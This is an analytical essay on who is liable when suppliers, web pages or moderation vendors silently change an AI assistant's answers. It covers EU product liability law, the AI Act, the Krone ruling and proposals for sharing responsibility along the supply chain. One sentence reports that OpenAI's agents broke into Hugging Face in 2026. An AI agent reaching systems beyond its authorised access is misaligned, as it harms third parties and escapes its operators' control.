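Suppose a software firm sells an AI assistant to a clinic in the Netherlands and has a contract with another company to supply the drug-interaction ratings the assistant uses. The supplier later downgrades the combination of an antidepressant and a common painkiller from "moderate" to "minor", and the assistant stops warning about it. A patient takes both drugs and goes to hospital with internal bleeding.

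The feed is a related service because the assistant can't check interactions without it, and it is within the firm's control because the firm connected it. If the warning should have been there, the assistant was less safe than patients could expect. The firm can't argue that the product was safe when it was sold, or that the supplier made the mistake, so it owes the patient full compensation. The supplier may also be liable for providing a defective component, although it could argue that it supplied only information.

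The firm's best argument is that the downgrade was correct. If good new evidence supported the "minor" rating and the patient was unlucky, there was no defect, and neither company owes anything under the directive. So showing that an answer changed and a patient was then hurt is not enough to establish liability.

### A page from a live search

Suppose the assistant searches the open web when its own library has no answer. The owner of a health website has just edited its page on paracetamol and typed a daily maximum of 8 grams instead of 4. The assistant repeats the figure, and a patient suffers liver damage.

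The page is hard to fit into the definitions. Its owner has no agreement with the software firm and has probably never heard of it, and the text is information, not a product. The search service is a related service, but it worked properly and returned a relevant page. The firm agreed to let the assistant search the web, but it can argue that this was not consent to the contents of every page.

The patient would do better to argue that the assistant is defective. A product that takes a dose from any page that ranks well, and repeats it without checking even when it is double the usual maximum, was arguably unsafe on the day it went on sale. If so, the firm can't claim that the defect arose later, and Article 13 prevents it from reducing the compensation by the website owner's share. The rule on internet access supports this argument, because it allows a manufacturer to be held liable for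 a product that is unsafe when the network fails, even though the manufacturer is not liable for the network.

It is uncertain how far a court would extend this reasoning. If the error had been on a national health service's page and the figure had been only slightly wrong, a court might decide that the assistant was as safe as the public could expect. Nicolas (2026), in the German news report *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only court decisions will show when software errors lead to compensation.

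### A moderation service that misses self-harm

Finally, suppose the firm sends every draft to an outside vendor's moderation service and blocks those with high scores for self-harm. The vendor retrains its model and the scores fall. Drafts that describe methods of self-harm start to reach patients, and a patient is seriously injured after following one.

The moderation service is a related service within the firm's control, so both companies can be liable. The patient is also helped by a rule that a court judging whether a product meant to prevent damage is defective must consider its failure to fulfil that purpose. The European Parliament and Council have smoke alarms in mind, but a self-harm filter serves much the same purpose. A single miss would prove little, since no filter catches everything. If the service caught 95% of dangerous drafts before the update and 60% afterwards, the patient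 would have a much stronger case.

The vendor has a defence that the firm lacks. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the product that contains the component. If the vendor had warned customers, as OpenAI does, that their policies might need recalibration, it could argue that its scores were sound and that the firm had designed a bad product by never adjusting its cut-off. If this defence succeeds, the firm alone must compensate the patient.

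### Recovering the money

Article 14 lets a manufacturer that has paid the patient try to recover money from any other company liable under Article 8, with the details set by national law. The manufacturer would have a reasonable claim against the supplier of the interaction ratings if the downgrade was a mistake. It would have no claim under the directive against the website's owner, who is not liable under Article 8. Its claim against the moderation vendor would depend on whether the vendor's defence succeeded.

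It would also depend on the contract. The ban on limiting liability protects the injured person, not the firm, so a vendor can still cap what it owes its business customers. Under a large vendor's standard terms, a small firm might recover as little as a clinic would. Article 12 of the directive does protect small companies that make software components, by letting them agree with the manufacturer that it won't seek to recover money from them. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) note in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that the German and Slovak drafts omitted this rule. The German government thought it unnecessary because existing contract law covers such agreements.

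A small manufacturer that buys from a large vendor has no matching protection. National law can't cap its liability to patients, so a single bad update could bankrupt it. If that happens, the directive allows but does not require governments to compensate the victims through special schemes.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

The EU directive does not apply directly, so each country has to write it into national law by December 9, 2026. Many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress.

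Germany has since passed its law. According to Nicolas, the law takes effect on December 9 and is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. Sweden will probably be a few weeks late. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from Sveriges riksdag, the Swedish parliament, gives January 1, 2027 as the proposed starting date. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by December 4. Until a country puts the directive into national law, an injured person there generally can't use it against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

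The national laws will also differ, although the directive is supposed to produce uniform rules. Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft leaves out the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany's keeps it. Denmark's draft makes distributors pay unless they show that they were not negligent. If a Danish clinic counts as the distributor of its assistant, it may have to prove that it took care. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on when courts should presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. At a roundtable in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent laws could divide the single market and lead to more litigation.

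### Harm that the directive leaves out

Article 6 limits compensation to cases of death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work. Victims of such damage can also recover financial losses that result from it, such as lost wages. According to the preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

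Jake Moffatt would therefore have had no claim under these rules, because he lost only money. The same applies to a tenant who misses a deadline for housing benefit because a city's chatbot relied on a page that had changed. If a publisher rewrites its articles and a government chatbot starts to favour one party as a result, nobody suffers any of the listed kinds of damage, however many voters read the answers. If an assistant begins to give worse medical advice to patients with foreign names, its manufacturer would not be liable for the discrimination, but a patient injured by the advice could claim for the injury.

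Other laws may help some of these people. The directive does not affect claims for breach of contract or negligence, or rights under data protection law. But it covers *values-relevant behaviour* unevenly, since it can be very strict about a missing overdose warning and offers no remedy for political slant. It also covers only the liability part of accountability. An injured patient can get compensation and, during a court case, some evidence, but the directive gives nobody a general right to an explanation or a corrected answer.

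### The AI Act and agreements with suppliers

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and punishes violations with fines. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, explains that the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Most of the demanding duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide whether someone can get a loan. A system that ranks emergency patients by urgency is also high-risk, but a chatbot that answers general health questions may not be.

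Article 25 of the Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk system, which is roughly the manufacturer, to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A provider could use the agreement to require a month's notice before a moderation vendor retrains its model. However, Article 25 does not expressly require notice of changes or settle who pays if a change causes harm. It also does little about websites that an assistant finds through search, because their owners never agreed to supply anything.

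Third parties that offer tools, services or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written-agreement requirement, unless what they offer is a general-purpose AI model. The directive similarly does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. So a volunteer who maintains a free interaction checker owes the software firm neither a written agreement nor compensation, and the firm takes the risk of using it. This seems fair, since the firm chose the checker and makes money from it.

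Article 25 is not yet in effect. The AI omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed most rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

Once the rules apply, they may also affect claims for compensation. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says a court may presume that a product was defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement, but breaching a purely formal requirement will typically not be enough. A missing supplier agreement would probably be a formal breach. A high-risk system that became unreliable whenever a supplier made a change might breach the Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness, and that breach would help the patient's claim more.

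### The dispute over new liability rules

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims easier to win by helping victims obtain evidence and allowing courts, in some cases, to presume that a company's fault caused the harm. It could also have helped with harms outside the product liability directive, such as discrimination or lost money, where national law compensates for them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

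The argument resumed in the European Parliament on October 22, 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked why AI companies should be different. In an earlier interview, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that the Act's fines can punish companies without compensating victims, who still have trouble proving fault and causation (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

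Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen had repeatedly said that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous AI agents. Jozef Síkela, who spoke for the Commission in the debate, said it had supported the proposal, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some of what the proposal addressed.

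Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because when AI injures someone, the new directive already treats it much like a phone charger. But Kokalari's reply does not answer Benifei, since a fine does not compensate the victim. The directive also has a gap in cases like the one that revived the debate. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face cannot. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service, which would often be the case when harm occurs during testing. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development.

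The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German conservative, also called for liability requirements and mandatory tests before AI systems go on sale. The Commission has not ruled out a new proposal. When it withdrew the old one, it said it would assess whether a new one was warranted, according to Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), a statement from a liberal group in the Parliament.

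Reviving the old proposal would help less with harm from unannounced changes than with many other harms, because victims would still have to show that someone was at fault. The tenant who lost housing benefit might get the chatbot's records and learn that a page had changed. But if the page's owner had told nobody, the manufacturer could reply that it had taken reasonable care and could not have known in time.

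## The case for holding the source responsible

If the owner of a web page changes a dose and tells nobody, the clinic and the software firm can truthfully say they did not know, but the owner can't. The third view is that the source should be held responsible for the consequences, because it knew of the change before anyone else and could have announced it more easily than others could discover it.

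Suppose a moderation vendor has *n* customers. Announcing an update costs the vendor *a*, and without an announcement each customer spends *m* on discovering the update. The announcement is cheaper overall whenever

$$a < nm$$

In a hypothetical case, an announcement that costs $2,000 might replace $300 of testing at each of 500 clinics, or $150,000 in total. The announcement also saves time, because a clinic that tests once a month will have used the new scores for about two weeks, on average, before a test detects the change.

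The saving is smaller than that, because the vendor can't predict how its update will affect each customer. It can report that scores for self-harm have risen by 0.05, but it doesn't know how many of the clinic's drafts lie just below the cut-off. The clinic still has to test, although it now knows when to test and what to look for. Some sources also learn of a change late. The owner of an interaction checker may license its ratings from a drug database and pass on a mistake without noticing it.

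How much a source owes also depends on what it has agreed to. A paid supplier has a contract and a public body has statutory duties, but a volunteer usually has neither. Some publishers write in the hope that chatbots will repeat them.

### Paid suppliers

The case is strongest against a supplier the clinic pays. It has a customer list, so it knows whom to warn, and it can include the cost of warnings in its price. It could reasonably owe its customers advance notice of any change that may alter results, a dated record of past versions, and a period in which they can keep using the old version. OpenAI's general warning that policies may need recalibration falls short because it doesn't give customers a date.

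Advance notice needs an exception for emergencies. If the vendor discovers that its checker rates a deadly combination as "minor", it should correct the rating at once and tell customers the same day.

The contract is the obvious means of enforcement, but a small clinic usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, including a cap on the vendor's liability. A modest reform would lift that cap for changes the vendor failed to announce. The vendor could keep the cap by emailing customers about the change. A large customer might be able to negotiate such a clause, but small ones would probably need a law requiring it.

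### Public bodies

A government health agency has no contract with the clinic, but it publishes pages so that people will rely on them. The US Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 requires agencies to give "adequate notice" when they start, substantially modify or end significant information products, as Doctors for America's *Memorandum in Support* (2025) sets out.

Doctors for America, an organisation of physicians and medical trainees, filed that memorandum in a lawsuit over missing health pages. On January 31, 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services and its agencies took down pages without advance notice or explanation, according to Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs. The government's personnel office had instructed the agencies to remove material that promoted "gender ideology". The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025)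 records that the organisation's members regularly used the pages when treating patients. On February 11, the court ordered the agencies to restore pages temporarily.

In July 2025 Judge John D. Bates ruled that the administration had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies’ Webpages, Data* quotes Bates's finding that officials had ordered the bulk removal of resources "on which the government had induced substantial and ongoing reliance". Public Citizen reports that hundreds of pages were restored and that 11 agencies acted unlawfully.

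Reliance is a good basis for a duty on public bodies because it explains why an agency owes something even to people it has never dealt with. But Bates wrote that the problem was less the underlying policy than how officials carried it out, so an agency with this duty may still withdraw a page if it follows a proper process.

The agencies also disputed that they had a duty to give notice before removing the pages. In OPM's *Defendants Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the government argued that merely making information unavailable did not violate the Paperwork Reduction Act, and that the plaintiffs could not enforce the Information Quality Act, another law on what agencies publish. In May, three months after the first order, the agencies still denied that they had this duty, according to Doctors for America's *Response to Defendants’ Status Report* (2025).

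These were bulk removals, and doctors noticed them quickly. A single altered figure on one page may not count as a substantial modification of a significant product, even if a chatbot repeats it to thousands of patients. The lawsuit also restored the pages but did not win compensation for anyone who had gone without them.

### Volunteers and free publishers

A charity that posts health leaflets, or a volunteer who maintains a free drug interaction checker, rarely knows which AI systems use the material, so neither can notify every deployer. But they could keep a public, dated history of their edits and correct serious errors reported to them. Wikipedia already publishes past versions of its articles, so a deployer's software can compare today's text with last month's.

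Enforcement is weak here. A charity's funders could make an edit history a condition of their grants, and deployers could refuse to use pages that lack one. Heavy penalties would probably do more harm than good, since a volunteer who faces a lawsuit over a free checker has good reason to take it offline. A commercial publisher with free pages can afford higher penalties, but an injured patient who wants compensation from it without proving fault would have to overcome a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product.

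### The *Krone* ruling

On December 31, 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a column on relieving rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. The author, a member of a religious order and an expert in herbal medicine, advised readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and removed it only after a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain.

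The reader sued the publisher and lost twice. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU's highest court whether a newspaper with harmful advice could be a defective product. It could not, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), a press release on the ruling. Under the 1985 directive, courts judged a product's safety by its own characteristics, including its presentation and use. The horseradish advice did not concern the newspaper as an object. It was a service that the paper merely carried, and the directive did not cover services. The Court thought that services needed separate legislation. (The European Commission had proposed some in 1990, but it never became law.)

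The ruling protects the publisher, the printer and the author from liability without fault. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, explains that the publisher might have been liable if the ink had caused the rash. Whether the publisher had editorial control over the text makes no difference. This is a serious obstacle to holding the source responsible, because the argument for doing so starts from who controlled the text and knew about the change.

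The Court was also concerned that strict liability would be unfair to publishers, who would have had little or no way to avoid it. The barristers' chambers 2TG covers this point in a note, *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021). Machnikowski agrees with the result but not with all the arguments for it in *Product Liability for Information products?* (2022).

The reader could still have sued for negligence where national law allowed it, and printing "hours" instead of "minutes" looks careless. A patient who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot would have a harder time suing the owner of the page the dose came from. The patient never visited that page, so its owner could deny owing a duty to someone who got a reworded version from another company's product.

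### Where a data feed ends and information begins

The 2024 directive leaves *Krone* largely intact for publishers. According to recital 13 of its preamble, information is not a product, and the liability rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. Mantrov, writing when the directive was still a proposal, expected *Krone* to be decided the same way under it, whether the advice appeared in print or online.

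Traffic data is information in the ordinary sense, yet the European Parliament and Council treat its continuous supply to a navigation system as a component. So the test can't simply be whether a supplier provides information.

A feed of drug-interaction ratings would probably count as a component too. Its supplier could still use the reasoning of *Krone* to argue that the feed worked perfectly because it delivered what the pharmacists had written, and that only the content was wrong. A patient could answer that this would make the traffic example nearly pointless, because a traffic feed could then be defective only if it broke down or garbled the data.

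Recital 16 helps the patient's case a little. It treats a digital file that controls a 3D printer or a drill as a product, unlike other digital files. The machine acts on the file without anyone deciding whether to follow it. A rating of "minor" that switches off a warning works in much the same way. But the recital covers only files for making physical objects, so a court might reject the analogy.

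If the supplier sends a paragraph of advice instead of a rating, and the model rewrites it for the patient, the advice looks more like a newspaper column, even if the supplier, the price and the mistake are the same. A supplier might then reduce its liability by switching from codes to prose, which would be a bad reason to choose a format. The law firm Linklaters warned of a similar problem in *Liability for Software under the current Product Liability Directive*, its comment on the old rules. If courts applied *Krone* strictly to software, the result could depend arbitrarily on how closely a program was connected to the device it ran on.

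A moderation vendor has less room to argue that its scores are information, because software generates them rather than an author. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) gives a content-moderation algorithm as an example of a tool whose developer can be liable if it is defective, even when the company using it sells a service. The institute tentatively distinguishes between a company that makes software available for customers to use and one that uses software itself to deliver a service, but it leaves the final answer to the Court of Justice.

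The directive is least likely to cover an ordinary web page, because the page is published text. The European Law Institute warns that even where the directive applies, causation may be hard to prove if an AI system's output only prompted a person to make a harmful decision.

### Publishers that want chatbots to repeat them

Some publishers hide who they are, and chatbots pass on their material without identifying who is behind it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this before the 2026 US midterm elections. Its analysts chose 12 partisan sites that resemble independent local news, six on the left and six on the right. They asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered.

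Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, according to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), which quotes the analysts' article in *Politico*. Only one answer noted that such a source was partisan. In the text, 7.7% of answers cited only these sites, though they listed other sources at the end.

ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. These figures are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would be 17 answers for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. If so, Copilot (54.2%) and Claude (50%) differ by only one answer, so the order in the middle of the ranking means little.

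Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts suggest this may be because the left-leaning sites posted far more often. The two shares add up to 48.2%, so apparently no answer cited disguised sites from both sides.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives two examples from Alaska's Senate race of sites whose names did not reveal who was behind them. American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, was behind *The Alaska Navigator*.

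The audit measured how much chatbots depend on such sites, but it did not compare their answers from before and after a site started or rewrote an article. The analysts picked topics that the sites had covered, so 48.2% is not the rate for election questions in general. They also did not measure whether anyone believed the answers or voted differently. The sites may have been written mainly for voters, with any effect on chatbots a secondary benefit.

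Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that all four routinely relied on foreign state-owned media, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). But Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that when NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. A chatbot that is good at spotting false claims may still repeat a true but one-sided article without mentioning who paid for it.

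A duty to disclose who owns and funds the site, in a form that software can read, would be more useful than an edit history, which would do little about this problem. Election law could enforce that duty against some political groups, but foreign propagandists would ignore it. Disclosure would help voters only if the chatbot passed it on.

### Ratings as another source

Deployers could instead consult a service that rates news sites, such as the one NewsGuard sells. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses", but they appear only for people who install its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month. The announcement does not describe a feature that OpenAI or Google built into its chatbot, so most users see no ratings.

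NewsGuard also has its own chatbot, which uses only sources that NewsGuard rates as generally reliable, so the company benefits commercially when its audits make rival chatbots look unreliable. That is a reason to want another group to repeat the work with its own choice of sites and questions. The conflict of interest doesn't make NewsGuard's count wrong, since anyone with the answers and the list of sites could check it.

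In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, a report in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, Sibarium (2026) objects that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. Sibarium also reports that in 2023 the company began offering AI developers its ratings in a machine-readable format. If a chatbot uses these ratings to filter its sources and NewsGuard lowers a newspaper's score below the chatbot's cut-off, that newspaper's reporting could disappear from answers overnight. NewsGuard would then owe its customers the same notice and version history as any other paid supplier.

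### Free speech and consent

Duties on sources can also threaten free speech. A newspaper that had to give notice before each edit would be slower to correct its mistakes, and one that risked having to pay whenever someone misused a health article might stop printing them. A duty to correct errors is even more dangerous if officials decide what counts as an error.

A duty to log edits would not delay publication, because the publisher can post the log after the edit, and the duty is the same whatever the article's opinion. Negligence law can deal with a publisher that knew its page listed a dangerous dose and left it up. A rule that every publisher must disclose its owners is harder to defend. The US Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for election advertising in *Citizens United* (2010), but a rule covering every political website would also expose people with good reasons to write anonymously,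 such as critics of a violent government.

The other objection is that a publisher never agreed to be part of an AI system. A patient who blogs about painkillers for other patients has not offered to supply a medical product. This objection fails for a paid supplier, which signed a contract. It is weak for a public agency that invites everyone to rely on its pages, and for a publisher that writes for chatbots.

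For the blogger, the objection is much stronger. The blogger could have blocked AI companies' software from reading the site, but many bloggers don't know how, and failing to block the companies is different from agreeing to supply them. Product liability has long applied to suppliers of raw materials, as the recitals in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VI v KRONE* (2021) show, but unlike the blogger, those suppliers put their materials into commercial production and could charge for the risk. The blogger sold nothing to the software firm, which chose to use the page and kept the revenue, so the firm has little claim to recover its losses from the blogger.

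## The case for dividing responsibility along the supply chain

Each of the first three views makes one party responsible for things it couldn't see or control. On the fourth view, this is unfair because the behaviour comes from parts working together, so each party should answer for the part it controls.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the *problem of many hands* to computers. The problem is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Software is especially prone to this because teams write it, often using other teams' components. Cobbe, Veale and Singh report in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that Nissenbaum also observed software companies claiming strong property rights in their programs while denying responsibility for harm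 caused by defects. Nissenbaum called the result a "vacuum" of accountability.

### Parts that other companies keep running

In the mid-1990s, companies typically sold software on physical media. A supplier's component could contain a bug, but the supplier couldn't change the component after the customer had installed it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has since become harder, because developers now assemble products from services that other companies continue to run. The data that flows between these companies links the chain. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a home thermostat that relies on a national weather service, which in turn relies on thermometers that other people own.

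A company that still runs its part of the supply chain can also change it. Cobbe and colleagues point out that providers' service agreements reserve the right to change, withdraw or cancel a service at will, and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use it. Customers accept these terms because they need the provider far more than the provider needs any one of them.

Even the companies involved can vary from one question to the next. The clinic's assistant might answer one patient from the clinic's own leaflets and call three outside services to answer another. Sometimes nobody can tell which companies contributed until the answer is finished.

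Dividing responsibility does not make everyone equally responsible. Cobbe and colleagues accept that some companies provide only supporting services that barely affect the result, while others control much of it. They see a partial precedent in European data protection law, which places most duties on the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that one chain of processing can have several controllers, and that a controller is not usually responsible for the stages before or after those it influences. But joint controllers must agree on who does what, and Cobbe and colleagues doubt that companies that have never heard of each other can do this.

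### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a party can't see the rest of its supply chain. A company generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those companies deal with. The clinic knows its software firm and may know who runs the interaction checker, but it probably doesn't know which drug database the ratings come from. The database's owner can't see the clinic either. It doesn't know that anyone there might need an explanation, so it doesn't know what records to keep.

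To judge the danger of a change, somebody has to know both how the part works and how people use it, but usually the supplier knows one and the deployer the other. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a deployer may never hear of a risk. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or they may not have noticed the risk themselves. The risk may also not exist until somebody combines the parts, in which case even completely open suppliers would have nothing to report.

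Some people also don't think it is their job to look. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about guidelines that ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often thought this was outside their power, ability or responsibility. They believed some of the work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain.

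That finding supports the view that there is a problem of many hands, but it also raises a difficulty for the proposed solution. A rule that each party answers for its own part could reinforce the engineers' belief that everything else is someone else's problem, and then nobody would check whether the parts still work together.

### A benefits adviser

In a hypothetical case, a city offers residents an AI adviser that tells them whether they can claim help with their rent. A software firm built the adviser around another company's model. The adviser gets its income limits from a data company, which collects them from government notices and distributes them as a feed.

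Until March the feed gives each limit before tax. The limit for a single person is $2,400 a month, and the adviser compares it with the resident's pay before tax. In March the data company switches to limits after tax, which most of its customers prefer, and the limit for a single person becomes $1,950. The company mentions the switch in its release notes, but nobody at the software firm reads them and the city never receives them. The adviser still compares the limit with pay before tax. A single resident who earns $2,200 before tax (about $1,790 after) still qualifies for help, but the adviser's answer is now no. It makes the same mistake with all single people who earn between $1,950 and $2,400 before tax.

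It is hard to identify a part that failed. The data company's figure is correct, the firm's comparison was right when the firm wrote it, the model follows its instructions, and the city has changed nothing. It seems fair to blame the data company for not warning people more prominently and the firm for not reading the notes, but neither mistake would have hurt anyone without the other.

Several proposals from 2026 offer concrete remedies for cases like this, which Cobbe and colleagues do not. The proposals differ in when they would help and in what each party would have to do.

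### Warning the city in advance

Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the city as the AI system's "user", their term for the organisation that puts the system to work. The city can't control everything the AI does, but it governs the service in which the AI acts. The other companies would also answer to the regulator, in proportion to what they contributed to the risk, what they knew, what they controlled and what they could have prevented.

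Contracts are one way to reach those companies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already requires financial firms that outsource work to make sure the supplier discloses "any development that may have a material impact" on its ability to do the work properly and lawfully. The supplier must also cooperate with the regulator and give it access to data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, these rules have led suppliers to offer special terms for financial customers, so the regulator indirectly reaches companies it doesn't regulate.

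If benefits offices had a similar rule, the city would have to get the software firm to promise it notice, and the firm would need the same promise from the data company. The data company would have to announce the switch, the firm would have to tell the city, and the city would have to act. The model developer would have nothing to do, which seems right.

The clause is weakly worded, because the data company could truthfully say that the switch had no effect on its ability to supply correct limits. A useful clause would require notice whenever a figure's meaning or unit changes, but the city would have to think of that beforehand. Reed and colleagues note that contracts work only if the buyer can specify what it needs to know, and that suppliers will often plead confidentiality. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on what to ask for. Suppliers would not have to agree to these requests,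 but they would find them harder to refuse.

Regulators can also supervise a supplier directly. The UK Treasury may designate a company as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption and undergo an annual review. In July, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to come under this regime by the end of 2026. The Treasury would not designate a small company that supplies the income limits for rent assistance, even though those limits matter to the people who need that help.

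Microsoft helped to fund this research. The paper's proposal to keep customers primarily responsible suits a large supplier like Microsoft, but its recommendation that customers' regulators also oversee suppliers suits Microsoft much less.

### Registering who holds each part

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes dealing with the change when it arrives, through a public register of AI systems and the data they use. Each entry would be tied to an identified person or company legally answerable for it, but the public record would leave out the name, much as a number plate can be traced to a car's owner without naming them. Liability for a failure could then go to whoever controls the part that failed. A company at the end of the chain would not become responsible for parts it can't control merely because the register ties the finished system to it.

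The register would identify data by a *digest*, a short code calculated from the contents. Changing a single figure changes the code, so each version of a dataset has its own. Software would check the relevant contracts and permissions before the AI acts. In one of the paper's military examples, this check rejects data whose digest or origin it can't verify.

The scheme has two possible results for the adviser. If the data company doesn't register the March version, the check fails and the adviser can't use the new limits. Residents then get no answer, which is better than a wrong one. If the company does register it, the digest matches and the adviser starts turning people away, as it would have without a register. The register would at least allow the new version to be traced to the data company.

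The register is less useful for allocating blame, because it is built on the assumption that some part failed. The data company holds the feed, but the feed is correct. The scheme's contracts are a better answer. They would combine ordinary language with rules that software can check. The firm and the data company could agree that the limit is always a pre-tax figure and label each figure accordingly, and the adviser would then reject any figure with the wrong label. This would work, but only if somebody foresaw the problem, and a company with that foresight could add the same check today without a register.

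The scheme also needs most of the market to join. Registered parties can refuse to deal with unregistered ones, but a volunteer with a useful web page is unlikely to sign up, so the adviser would have to ignore the page or use it outside the scheme. There is no evidence yet on how well the scheme works. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations but have not reported results. They also have a stake in the scheme's success because they are developing the protocols it depends on.

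### Watching for wrong answers

If no warning comes and the data pass every check, someone still has to notice that residents are getting wrong answers. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, put most weight on this monitoring. They argue that developers can't predict many of the harms that language models cause, and they cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s finding that systems often do well in tests and then behave unpredictably in use. So they want everyone in the chain, along with auditors, insurers, charities and governments, to monitor outcomes after release. Each layer would be accountable for its own contribution and would pass evidence about its reliability down the chain in documents, certificates and contracts.

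The city would track the share of people the adviser turns away, and would investigate if it jumped in March. The software firm would log which limit the adviser used for each answer. A tenants' charity might be the first to notice a problem, when several clients with similar pay report the same refusal. The data company would need a way to receive such reports and a duty to respond to them.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez overlook the data company, though. Their core supply chain consists of model developers, application developers and users. They suggest that the leading AI labs will usually see problems most directly and react fastest. Here the lab would see nothing wrong, because its model received a limit of $1,950 and pay of $2,200 and compared them correctly. Their principle that each layer is responsible for its contribution extends easily to a data supplier, but a regulator that copied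 their list of parties would leave out the data company, which made the change.

They are more persuasive about human reviewers. They describe a therapist who supervises several chatbots at once and takes over when one of them produces a warning sign. The therapist is blamed when something goes wrong but has little power to prevent it. A caseworker who checks the adviser's refusals would be in the same position, because the arithmetic on the screen is correct and nothing there shows that the limit now means something different. It would be wrong to call that caseworker a safeguard and then hold them responsible.

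Besides costing money, monitoring creates a legal risk for the city. Reed and colleagues point out that an organisation that barely monitors its AI can plausibly say it didn't know about a problem, while one that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself. If the city's own chart shows refusals rising in March and nobody acts until May, the chart will be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Regulators can reduce this risk by treating organisations more leniently when they report their own failures, as Britain's data protection regulator says it does.

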